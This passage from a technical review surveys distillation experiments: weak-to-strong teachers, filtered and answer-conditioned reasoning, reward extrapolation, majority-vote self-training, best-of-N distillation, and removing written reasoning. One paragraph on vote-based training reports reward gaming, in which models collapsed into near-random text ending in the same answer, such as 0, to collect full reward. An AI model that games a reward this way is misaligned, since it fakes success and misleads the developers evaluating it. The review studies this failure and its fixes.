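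and Lu and Liu tried six values of $w$ for each teacher. The table shows how much the best value lowered the student's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on 11 collections unlike its training data. The baseline is the same model without a teacher.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −3.2% | −1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
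| 50 billion | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 billion | 3.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 300 billion | 4.4% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

The teacher equal to the student, with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training, lowered the student's perplexity by 3.5%, which put the student ahead of the teacher. A teacher less than half the student's size, with the same amount of training, still helped a little. The largest teacher became less useful when its training increased from 100 to 300 billion tokens, which is consistent with the capacity gap. Weak teachers worked best at $w=0.2$, where the student learns mainly from the real text. Busbridge and colleagues' students learned from the teacher alone, so they lacked this protection against a weak teacher.

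The evidence is thinner for teachers that were weaker in both size and training. In Lu and Liu's most striking case, a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by about half a percentage point, or 1.3% of its baseline value. The same teacher made the student's perplexity worse, both on text like the training data and on other text. Two ordinary 3.8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed scored 42.9% and 42.2% on those benchmarks, so half a point could be chance. Lu and Liu also leave out the teacher's compute, as Busbridge and colleagues do in their most favourable scenario.

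### The difference between two weaker models

A weak teacher's consistent mistakes are the hardest obstacle for all these methods. In July 2026, Yu, Xu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, tried to cancel them out by using two small models, one better than the other. At each token they subtract the worse model's logits $z_-$ from the better model's logits $z_+$ and add the difference to the logits of the student's starting version:

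$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(z_{\text{start}}+k\,(z_+-z_-)\bigr).$$

The student then learns from $p$ by on-policy distillation. Suppose the starting version gives the right next step a logit of 1 and a wrong one a logit of 2, so it takes the right step 27% of the time. If the better small model's logit for the right step is 2 higher than the worse one's, and their logits for the wrong step are equal, then at $k=1$ the target gives the right step a probability of 73%. Subtracting the small models' logits cancels any mistake they share equally.

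In the main experiment, the small models were a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning, and the student was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives average single-sample accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 54.8% |
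| Small model after reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Student before distillation | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Student taught by the improved small model alone | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| Student taught by the difference | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The student taught by the difference beat its better teacher at mathematics but not at programming. In a small comparison on tasks outside mathematics, a student trained only on mathematics also beat that teacher on graduate-level science questions, 56.5% to 51.8%, and narrowly at following instructions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, another paper from 2026, also transfers the change that reinforcement learning made in a smaller model.

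This teacher was smaller than the student but nearly three times as accurate at mathematics, so calling it "weak" is misleading. Yu and colleagues ran a stricter test with two ordinary Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both worse than the student. The student's average rose from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% in programming. The training used no ground-truth answers, so the gain must have come from the difference between the two small models and from what the student already knew.

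Much of the six-point gain may come from ability the student already had. Yu and colleagues kept the student's long-reasoning mode switched off, and in *Solving Without Stopping* that mode improved the same model's mathematics by far more than six points. A comparison that gives the student extra compute through its own reasoning mode would help to settle this.

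## Experiments on filtering and correcting a teacher's output

A developer can also improve what the teacher provides. Filtered distillation trains the student only on answers that pass a check, while other methods change the training signal. Both approaches have produced students that surpass their teachers, though often partly because of the check.

### What a check adds

Suppose a teacher answers 30% of questions correctly, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker passes 285 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 80% of the kept answers are right. A student that learned to answer like the kept data would easily beat its teacher in the single-answer comparison. The checker adds information that the teacher's raw output lacks, namely which answers are right. It may get this from an answer key, a proof checker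 or a set of tests for a program.

The 80% figure is based on every question being equally hard for the teacher. In practice, the result depends on how often the teacher solves each question.

| Teacher's success rate on a question | Share of answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 93% |
| 30% | 36% | 80% |
| 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

If the teacher never solves a question, a perfect checker rejects all of its answers and the question drops out of the training data. If the checker is imperfect, any answers it passes are wrong. Either way, the student gets no correct answers to learn from on the questions where the teacher is weakest.

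Taking more samples helps only with questions the teacher can sometimes solve. At a 5% success rate, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 34% of the time. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) had a model rank items for users and sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts. Only 32% of the prompts produced a response that passed the check, so filtering lost the other 68%. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own passing responses didn't improve its performance on the development data.

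### STaR and rejection sampling

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a filter to train a model on its own reasoning in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and had the new model attempt the questions again. After several rounds, the model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% to 68.8%.

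Since teacher and student began as the same model, the new information came from the answer key. But fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave only 60.0% accuracy, even though it used all the training questions and STaR used 70% of them. Adding the model's own reasoning therefore made the answer key more useful.

The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, so Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer to each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. This step, which they call rationalization, raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and even with rationalization, just 29% of the training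 problems contributed any data.

A right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning when guessing is easy. If 30% of attempts use sound reasoning and the rest are random guesses among five options, 68% of the right answers come from sound reasoning. With two options, the share falls to 46%. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more attempts at a higher temperature made their models worse, because more of the right answers came with bad reasoning.

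Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many solutions to each question and keeps the correct ones. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version that keeps solutions with different calculations, so the student sees several ways to reach the same answer. According to *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the ideal student in this kind of training reasons as the teacher does in its successful attempts. Each question counts in proportion to the teacher's success rate. A question the teacher solves 80% of the time has eight times the weight of one it solves 10% of the time, unless the developer keeps the same number of solutions for each.

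Rejected attempts can also be informative. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made a wider variety of errors on harder problems. A majority vote can average out such scattered errors.

### Weaker teachers with the same compute

A smaller teacher can make more attempts with the same compute. Suppose a strong teacher solves a problem 40% of the time, while a weak one solves it 20% of the time using a third of the compute. Three weak attempts include at least one right answer 49% of the time, compared with 40% for one strong attempt. With thirty weak attempts or ten strong ones, both teachers almost always succeed, so the weak teacher's advantage nearly disappears.

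Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* with two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, on the MATH set of competition problems. They kept the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. At the smaller budget, the weaker teacher, Gemma2-9B, had 11% higher coverage (the share of problems with at least one right solution) and gave 86% more distinct right solutions per problem. But it reached about 7% more right answers through wrong reasoning, according to ratings of 50 solutions from each model.

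The table shows how much better each student did with the weaker teacher's data than with the stronger teacher's, as a percentage of its accuracy.

| Student | Three weak attempts against one strong | Thirty weak attempts against ten strong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, the weaker teacher itself | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B, the stronger teacher itself | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The 27-billion-parameter model thus learned more from a weaker model's filtered solutions than from its own.

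Further tests show that, for the Gemma pair, the weaker teacher's advantage came from combining attempts that took less compute with a reliable check. When both teachers made one attempt per problem, the weaker teacher's data produced worse students. When Bansal and colleagues removed the answer key, more than 65% of both teachers' solutions were wrong, and the stronger teacher's students did slightly better. Using a language model as the judge cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but the stronger teacher still had a small lead.

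The comparison between Gemini 1.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro depended less on the check. Bansal and colleagues matched the two by price, so Flash got 35 attempts for each one from Pro. Students of Flash did 11% to 32% better than students of Pro, and they still did better without the answer key. But price is only a rough guide to compute, and Pro got only one attempt per problem. Without any filter, two of the three students learned more from five Flash attempts per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained many more wrong solutions.

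### How good the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a threshold for two-class problems. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate, $\phi$ the probability that the checker keeps a right label and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if $(1-e)\phi>e\psi$, or

$$e<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

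For a simplified family of data and a linear student with unlimited examples, Feng and colleagues prove that the student matches the best possible classifier below this threshold and learns the exact opposite above it. Without a check, $\phi=\psi$ and the threshold is 50%. The checker from the first example, with $\phi=0.95$ and $\psi=0.10$, raises it to 90.5%. The checker doesn't have to be perfect because the student averages out the remaining errors, as in the voting argument. But a teacher can be below the threshold for the whole dataset and still be consistently wrong about one kind of example. If it calls every Pomeranian a cat, all the Pomeranian labels that pass the check are wrong.

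Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a program can check exactly. When the model gave a single answer, it was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. Among its 50 most probable candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the model often produced a good answer without ranking it first.

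They then trained new transformers on up to 10 million of the first one's guesses. The students did worse than their teacher when no checker filtered the guesses, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect checker. Students began to beat the teacher when the checker kept every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones, which left about a third of the training answers right. This works for the same reason that an option can win a vote among many without a majority.

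A strong model can be a poor checker. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, had it summarise a larger set, and tried three ways of selecting summaries to train a student. Choosing those with the most words in common with human-written summaries worked best, but it relied on the human summaries as an answer key. Choosing those that Llama-2 itself found most probable also produced a student that beat its teacher. Choosing with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries by the same word-overlap measure, did about as well as picking at random. Developers should therefore test a checker on outputs from the teacher it will check, which needs only a small sample with known answers.

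Repeated filtering can make the checker's mistakes matter more. In the first example, 80% of the kept answers are right. If a student reproduces that rate and the checker makes fresh random errors in the next round, 97.5% of the newly kept answers are right. If the checker always passes the same wrong answers, the share stays at 80%. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a related result for simple models: filtering helps at first, but repeated training converges on the knowledge built into the checker, so the checker rather than the teacher limits how good the student can get.

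For programming, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns that overly strict tests discard useful solutions, and cites a comparison in which filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement. For tasks with no exact check, such as essay writing, *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) recommends a standard that doesn't change along with the student, such as a scoring guide or a separate teacher.

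### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Rationalization gives the student examples for questions the teacher can't solve, but it can do damage that a check on final answers doesn't detect. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, the model saw only the problem, and in the other, it also saw the right answer and was told to write reasoning that reached it. The researchers kept only solutions with right final answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. They repeated the procedure with programming problems.

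| Test | Student of reasoning written without the answer | Student of reasoning written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competitions | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+, programming | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the first set barely changed performance, while training on the second seriously reduced it. In reasoning written towards a known answer, the answer often appears early and is then justified. The student trained on the second set learned to reason this way, which is of little use when the answer is unknown. It also failed to reach any final answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

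To find which part of the solutions caused the harm, Lee and colleagues took the 438 that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. A student trained on these scored 64.2% on MATH-500, compared with 94.0% for a student trained on solutions to the same problems written without the answer. They then deleted the one line in each solution where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of the text, and trained again. The score rose to 88.8%, recovering 83% of the loss. Two other training runs on the unedited solutions scored 66.0% and 71.8%, so the true share may be somewhat smaller, though still large.

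The wording of the instruction also mattered. When the model saw the answer but had to derive the solution before giving it, the student scored 90.7%. With two neutral instructions, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to argue towards the answer, and only a little from letting it see the answer.

Copying the STaR recipe, with hints only for the problems the model had failed, lowered the score from 95.2% to 91.2%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zelikman and colleagues. On question-answering tests, hints helped their model most clearly with multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found that hints did no harm. Their model, GPT-J, also had little reasoning ability to lose.

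Filtering a model's own solutions doesn't reliably help, even without hints. Lee and colleagues tried it on eight models that could already reason at length, and only three improved on MATH-500. The largest gain was from 79.6% to 89.7%, and the largest loss was from 77.8% to 65.8%. When the teacher and student are the same model, all the new information has to come from the answer key, and a strong model may learn little from being told which of its solutions to familiar kinds of problems are right.

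### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so the developer can correct the teacher's grades instead. The reward extrapolation method of Yang and colleagues uses a reference model $r$, usually the student before distillation. The student $q$ learns from the teacher $p$ by maximizing

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{p}{r}\right]-D(q\,\|\,r).$$

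The first term rewards text that is more probable under the teacher than under the reference model. The second penalizes the student for moving away from the reference model. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary on-policy distillation. A larger $\lambda$ gives the reward more weight, so the student's target lies beyond the teacher.

Suppose a problem has two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning has raised the probability of the right one from 40% in the reference model to 70% in the teacher. At $\lambda=1.25$, the student's target is 76%. The method extends the change made by the teacher's training whether or not that change was an improvement. If training had instead lowered the probability of the right step from 40% to 30%, the target would be 28%.

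Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and another on programming, both by reinforcement learning, and used them to teach the original model. The table gives average single-sample accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
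| Specialist teacher for that subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student at $\lambda=1$ | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student at $\lambda=1.25$ | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| One student of both teachers at $\lambda=1.25$ | 47.7% | 62.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics came before distillation, from reinforcement learning that checked the teacher's answers and rewarded correct ones. Extrapolation added about two points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%, so the student's lead wasn't just a result of stopping the teacher's training slightly early. But with teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the single-teacher student's lead shrank to 0.3 points in mathematics and was 1.2 points in programming.

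These small leads may also slightly overstate the students' advantage. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda=1.25$ after comparing several values on the same tests, and $\lambda=1.5$ sometimes made training unstable. Extrapolation also made the students write longer answers, so they used more inference compute than their teachers. A comparison at equal answer length would show how much of the lead remains.

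Extrapolation narrowed the gap to a much stronger teacher but didn't close it. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher scored 59.7% in mathematics, while its 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3% with extrapolation.

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retested the method on six mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen3 teachers, extrapolation beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 1.3 to 4.3 points. With MiMo-7B-RL, a teacher from another model family, it lowered the student's average from 50.7% to 44.4%. A likely reason is that unrelated models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with correct reasoning, and extrapolation amplifies all of these differences. Even within the Qwen3 family, Fang and colleagues found that teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly on wording and formatting tokens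 as on mathematical ones. Yang and colleagues suggest using the teacher's earlier version as the reference model, which isolates what the teacher's reinforcement learning changed, but developers don't always have access to that version.

Fang and colleagues' own method gives the teacher a smaller role. It measures how the student's probabilities differ from those of its pretrained base model, and strengthens these changes only where the teacher agrees with their direction. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 76.1%, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher, and beat the teacher on four of the six benchmarks. The teacher's check was still essential. When it was removed in a test with a smaller student, the answers were about six tokens long and the score was zero.

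The teacher in the winning case had more parameters in total than its student but used fewer for each token, only about 3 billion. Fang and colleagues kept the student's long-reasoning mode off, as Yu and colleagues did, so some of the student's rise from 37.0% to 76.1% may come from ability it already had.

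## Experiments on training extra inference computation into a model

A model often answers better when it has more inference compute. A developer can train the model on these better answers so that it produces them with less compute, and then repeat the process. In this setup, the teacher is the student with extra inference compute.

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced this loop in 2017 as expert iteration, using the board game Hex. A slow search guided by a neural network chose moves, the network learned to predict those moves, and the improved network guided the next search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, it eventually reached 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification applies the loop to questions too hard for people to judge directly. A person splits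 a question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the model learns to give the combined answer in a single step.

Training extra computation into a language model can mean two things. The model may still write out its reasoning but need only one sample where it used to need many, or it may answer immediately with no written reasoning, which is much harder on some tasks.

### Training on majority votes

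*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) suggested using majority votes as training data, so that a model could give better answers in a single run. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all the solutions that reached the most common answer, without using any ground-truth answers.

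*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The process then repeats with the updated model.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) introduces CANON, which replaces the reward with on-policy distillation. The student model writes 32 solutions per question. A frozen copy of it is given one solution that reached the majority answer and computes next-token probabilities along all 32. The student, which sees only the question, learns to match those probabilities. The main experiments also used test questions for training, without their answers.

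| Study | Model and test | One answer, before | Vote, before | One answer, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | PaLM, GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | PaLM, OpenBookQA (everyday science) | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 66.4% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AMC (competition problems) | 66.0% | 83.1% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
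| Gkountouras and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GPQA (graduate science) | 43.9% | 62.1% | 54.6% | 64.7% |

After training, PaLM's single answers beat the original model's voted answers on three of six tests and came within 2 points on the others. PaLM had not trained on the test questions, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. A 62-billion-parameter student trained on PaLM's voted solutions scored 57.4% on GSM8K, slightly above the original PaLM's 56.5% with one answer and far below its 74.4% with a vote.

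MATH-500 shows the largest gain over the original vote, but the starting score probably understates the model's ability. Before training, a smaller model of the same series solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% with an average of 624 tokens. Many of the early failures were probably answers that hit the token limit or lacked a readable final result, which would also have weakened the vote. Gkountouras and colleagues add that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. When they ran test-time reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well, its AMC score rose only from 66.0% to 70.3%.

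CANON did better on the same problems with about a seventh of the compute, but its single answers stayed below the original vote on all five tests. On the four harder ones, it closed 43% to 61% of the gap between a single answer and the vote. Most of the gain came from the reasoning in the solution that the frozen copy read. On AMC, the student reached 69.5% when the copy saw only the majority answer and 69.9% when it saw a solution to a different problem. With a solution checked against the answer key, the student reached 76.9%, hardly better than CANON's 76.5%. On GPQA, where the vote was less reliable, the checked solution gave 62.5%, compared with CANON's 54.6%.

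### What wrong votes do

Drawing more samples can't correct a wrong majority, which may look just as decisive as a right one, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. In CANON's results on 1,493 combinations of model and question, single-sample accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the right answer led with less than half the votes. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer had at least half, but there were only 41 such cases.

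Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong vote still produces mostly correct rewards. If ten samples contain one right answer, two that share a mistake and seven with different mistakes, the shared mistake wins the vote, but the seven other wrong answers correctly earn nothing. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right for 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% somewhat overstates how good the rewards are, because when the vote is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is wrong.

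*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Each training step combines the signals from hundreds of questions, and a question's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their combined push grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The signals from true answers partly agree with one another, so their combined push eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions. Flipping 30% of the true rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the update, but flipping about the same share by a rule based on answer length made the update point slightly away from the right direction. Errors cancel across questions only when they are scattered rather than shared, much as in a vote on a single question.

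Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once on votes and once on true answers, and tested both versions on MATH-500 problems outside the training data. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote, originally 74.7%, rose to 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes thus mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably. However, of 66 hard problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times as many as chance changes between samples would explain.

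Longer training can destroy these gains, because a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes over 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on other tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer each time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then answers 0. It also answers 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and earns full reward for both. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on votes.

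Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by taking all the votes from the original model, training only on the easiest third of the problems, or using a small set of correct answers to decide when to stop.

### Distilling the best of N samples

Votes don't work for summaries or conversation, where two answers are rarely identical. A developer can instead draw $N$ answers and keep the one that a reward model, a model trained to score answers, rates highest. If $\pi(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $u(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score lower, the kept answer has approximately the distribution

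$$\pi_N(y)=N\,u(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y).$$

Keeping the best of $N=4$ samples makes an answer of median quality half as likely and one of the very best four times as likely. The kept answer outscores a fresh sample with probability $N/(N+1)$, or 80%.

BOND, which Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, trains a model to produce this distribution with one sample. It reaches a large $N$ by repeating training steps that use a small $N$. If a student perfectly matched the best of 4 samples from the original model, and then the best of 4 of its own, it would match the best of 16 from the original. The BOND experiments measured reward-model scores on summaries and chat, so they don't show how accuracy changed. A similar method, BoNBoN, learns from both the best and the worst of the $N$ samples.

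If answers are either right or wrong and the scorer is perfect, keeping the best of four samples raises a 30% success rate to 76%, and the student is trained to match that rate with one sample. But a reward model makes mistakes, and it tends to make the same kind on many questions. Wilson and colleagues found that the expected update based on one reward model differed slightly but measurably from the update based on true answers, while the update based on majority votes did not.

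Some developers may want the opposite, a model that works best when they sample it many times. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) gave little weight to training questions that a model would almost certainly solve at least once in 64 attempts, and more to the rest. On a mathematics benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 67.6% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its single-sample accuracy was lower, at 13.5% compared with 15.8%, though that difference could be due to chance.

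### Answering without written reasoning

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if certain text were in its prompt when it isn't. Anthropic researchers used it in 2021 to build the effect of a long prompt into a model. In 2022, Snell, Klein and Zhong extended it to written reasoning. They took a model that had learned to add eight-digit numbers step by step and trained it to give the answer without writing out the steps.

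CANON is also a form of context distillation, but its student still writes out its reasoning. In *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a related method with reference solutions supplied from outside, which raised the average mathematics scores of Qwen3 models by up to 5.9 points. They warn that a teacher that sees a full solution can be too certain at each step to give useful guidance, so for each token their method chooses among teachers that see different parts of the solution.

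In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to remove the written reasoning entirely. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer unlabelled questions with various slow methods, kept the answers its samples agreed on, and trained it to give those answers immediately. The table gives approximate accuracies.

| Task | Immediate answer, before | Slow method | Immediate answer, after |
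|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 30% | 45% | 98% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it | 56% | 77% | 76% |
| Trivia questions that include a misleading opinion | 52% | 76% | 81% |
| GSM8K word problems | under 10% | over 50% | under 10% |

For the first three tasks, the slow methods reworded the question or removed misleading text before answering. The filter probably explains much of the student's large lead on last letters, since the slow method was right less than half the time in a single attempt. On GSM8K, the slow method was step-by-step reasoning, and training the model to skip it failed.

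PaLM showed a similar contrast after Huang and colleagues trained it on both reasoned and immediate answers. On OpenBookQA, it scored 92.0% when answering immediately, close to the 93.0% it scored with reasoning and above the 90.0% it had scored before training by voting over reasoned answers. On GSM8K, its score without reasoning rose from 17.9% to 32.2%, still far below the 73.5% it scored with reasoning.

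Removing the reasoning gradually works better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models on full written solutions, then deleted the steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, while training continued. GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. When trained on the answers alone, it couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits. Mistral 7B solved just over half of the GSM8K problems without written steps and about two thirds with them.

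Other methods replace written steps with latent steps, which are internal vectors that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Coconut swaps one written step at a time for a latent one. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compared several such methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored 61.9% on GSM8K with written equations averaging 27 tokens. With six latent steps instead, Coconut scored 45.3% and the best method of this type scored 54.0%. On more realistic reasoning, which averaged about 350 tokens, the best latent method tested kept about 40% of the accuracy of written reasoning.

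### Why the number of layers matters

A language model processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer uses only the results of the layers below it. If one step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, it has to happen in a later layer. A model with $L$ layers can therefore do at most about $L$ rounds of dependent work before it produces its first token. Writing that token and reading it back starts a new pass from the bottom layer. After $n$ tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of dependent work is about

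$$(n+1)L.$$

Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so 200 tokens of reasoning raise the limit on sequential layer computations from 80 to about 16,000. Training changes what each layer computes, but not the number of layers. Latent steps also raise the limit because they return to the bottom layer, but six of them raise it only sevenfold.

The limit applies to work that has to happen in order, and many tasks that people do step by step don't require that. A model can tell which way up a coin is by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. It can find the last letters of several words separately. Much of multiplication can also be done in parallel, so GPT-2 Small's success doesn't contradict the limit. Suppose a list shows whom each person passes a parcel to, and the model has to say who holds it after a thousand passes. Following the list one pass at a time would need far more than 80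 layers, but the model can first work out where two passes lead from each person, then four, then eight, and so reach a thousand in about ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal have proved limits on what transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute, and theorists believe that some tasks have no shortcut of this kind for long inputs.

The limit alone probably doesn't explain the failure on GSM8K, whose problems need between two and eight steps. An 80-layer model might have enough layers for those, and Mistral 7B solved many of them with 32. The training method probably explains part of the difference. Deng and colleagues also used an enlarged set of several hundred thousand problems, which helped.

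### How many rounds help

Each successful round narrows the accuracy gap between a single answer and the majority vote, which leaves less for the model to learn in the next round. CANON's first round on AMC reduced this gap from 17.1 points to 9.0. A second round, with new solutions and a new frozen copy, raised single-sample accuracy from 76.5% to 77.4%, and a third lowered it to 76.4%. Gkountouras and colleagues conclude that at most one additional round helps. Even that may be optimistic, because when they drew 64 new samples per problem, the second-round model scored 75.7% and the first-round model 77.1%. They also trained on a larger pool of 339 problems, which included the AMC ones, and tested on AIME 2024. The second round lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 38.8%, but this is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems.

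It's less clear how long a model can benefit from its own votes when it renews them at every training step. Shafayat and colleagues got similar accuracy and more stable training with fixed votes from the original model, which suggests that renewing the votes added little. Wilson and colleagues found that fresh votes reproduced much more of the update that true answers would produce than the original model's votes did. But over the nine successive steps they measured, the errors from fresh votes built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

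AlphaGo Zero's training loop kept improving its network for 40 days and 29 million games. The network learned from both the search's preferred moves and the winner of each game. The rules of Go determine the winner, no matter how high a probability the network gives to a mistaken move.

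## Experiments on quality loss over successive generations

Many chains of models have no outside check like the rules of Go, and they can lose quality at each step. Researchers call this model collapse. Average accuracy can fall, and rare words, facts and phrasings can disappear. Many of these rare items can be lost before average scores change noticeably.

### How errors compound

Suppose a very simple model describes people's heights with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which has a mean and a variance. The first model fits its curve to $M$ real measurements. Each later model fits its own to $M$ heights drawn from the model before it. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always sits a little too close to the sample, so the estimate is on average too small by a factor of $1-1/M$. These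 shortfalls multiply, and after $n$ generations the expected variance is

$$\mathbb E[\sigma_n^2]=\left(1-\frac1M\right)^n\sigma_0^2 .$$

With $M=100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With $M=1000$, 90% is left.

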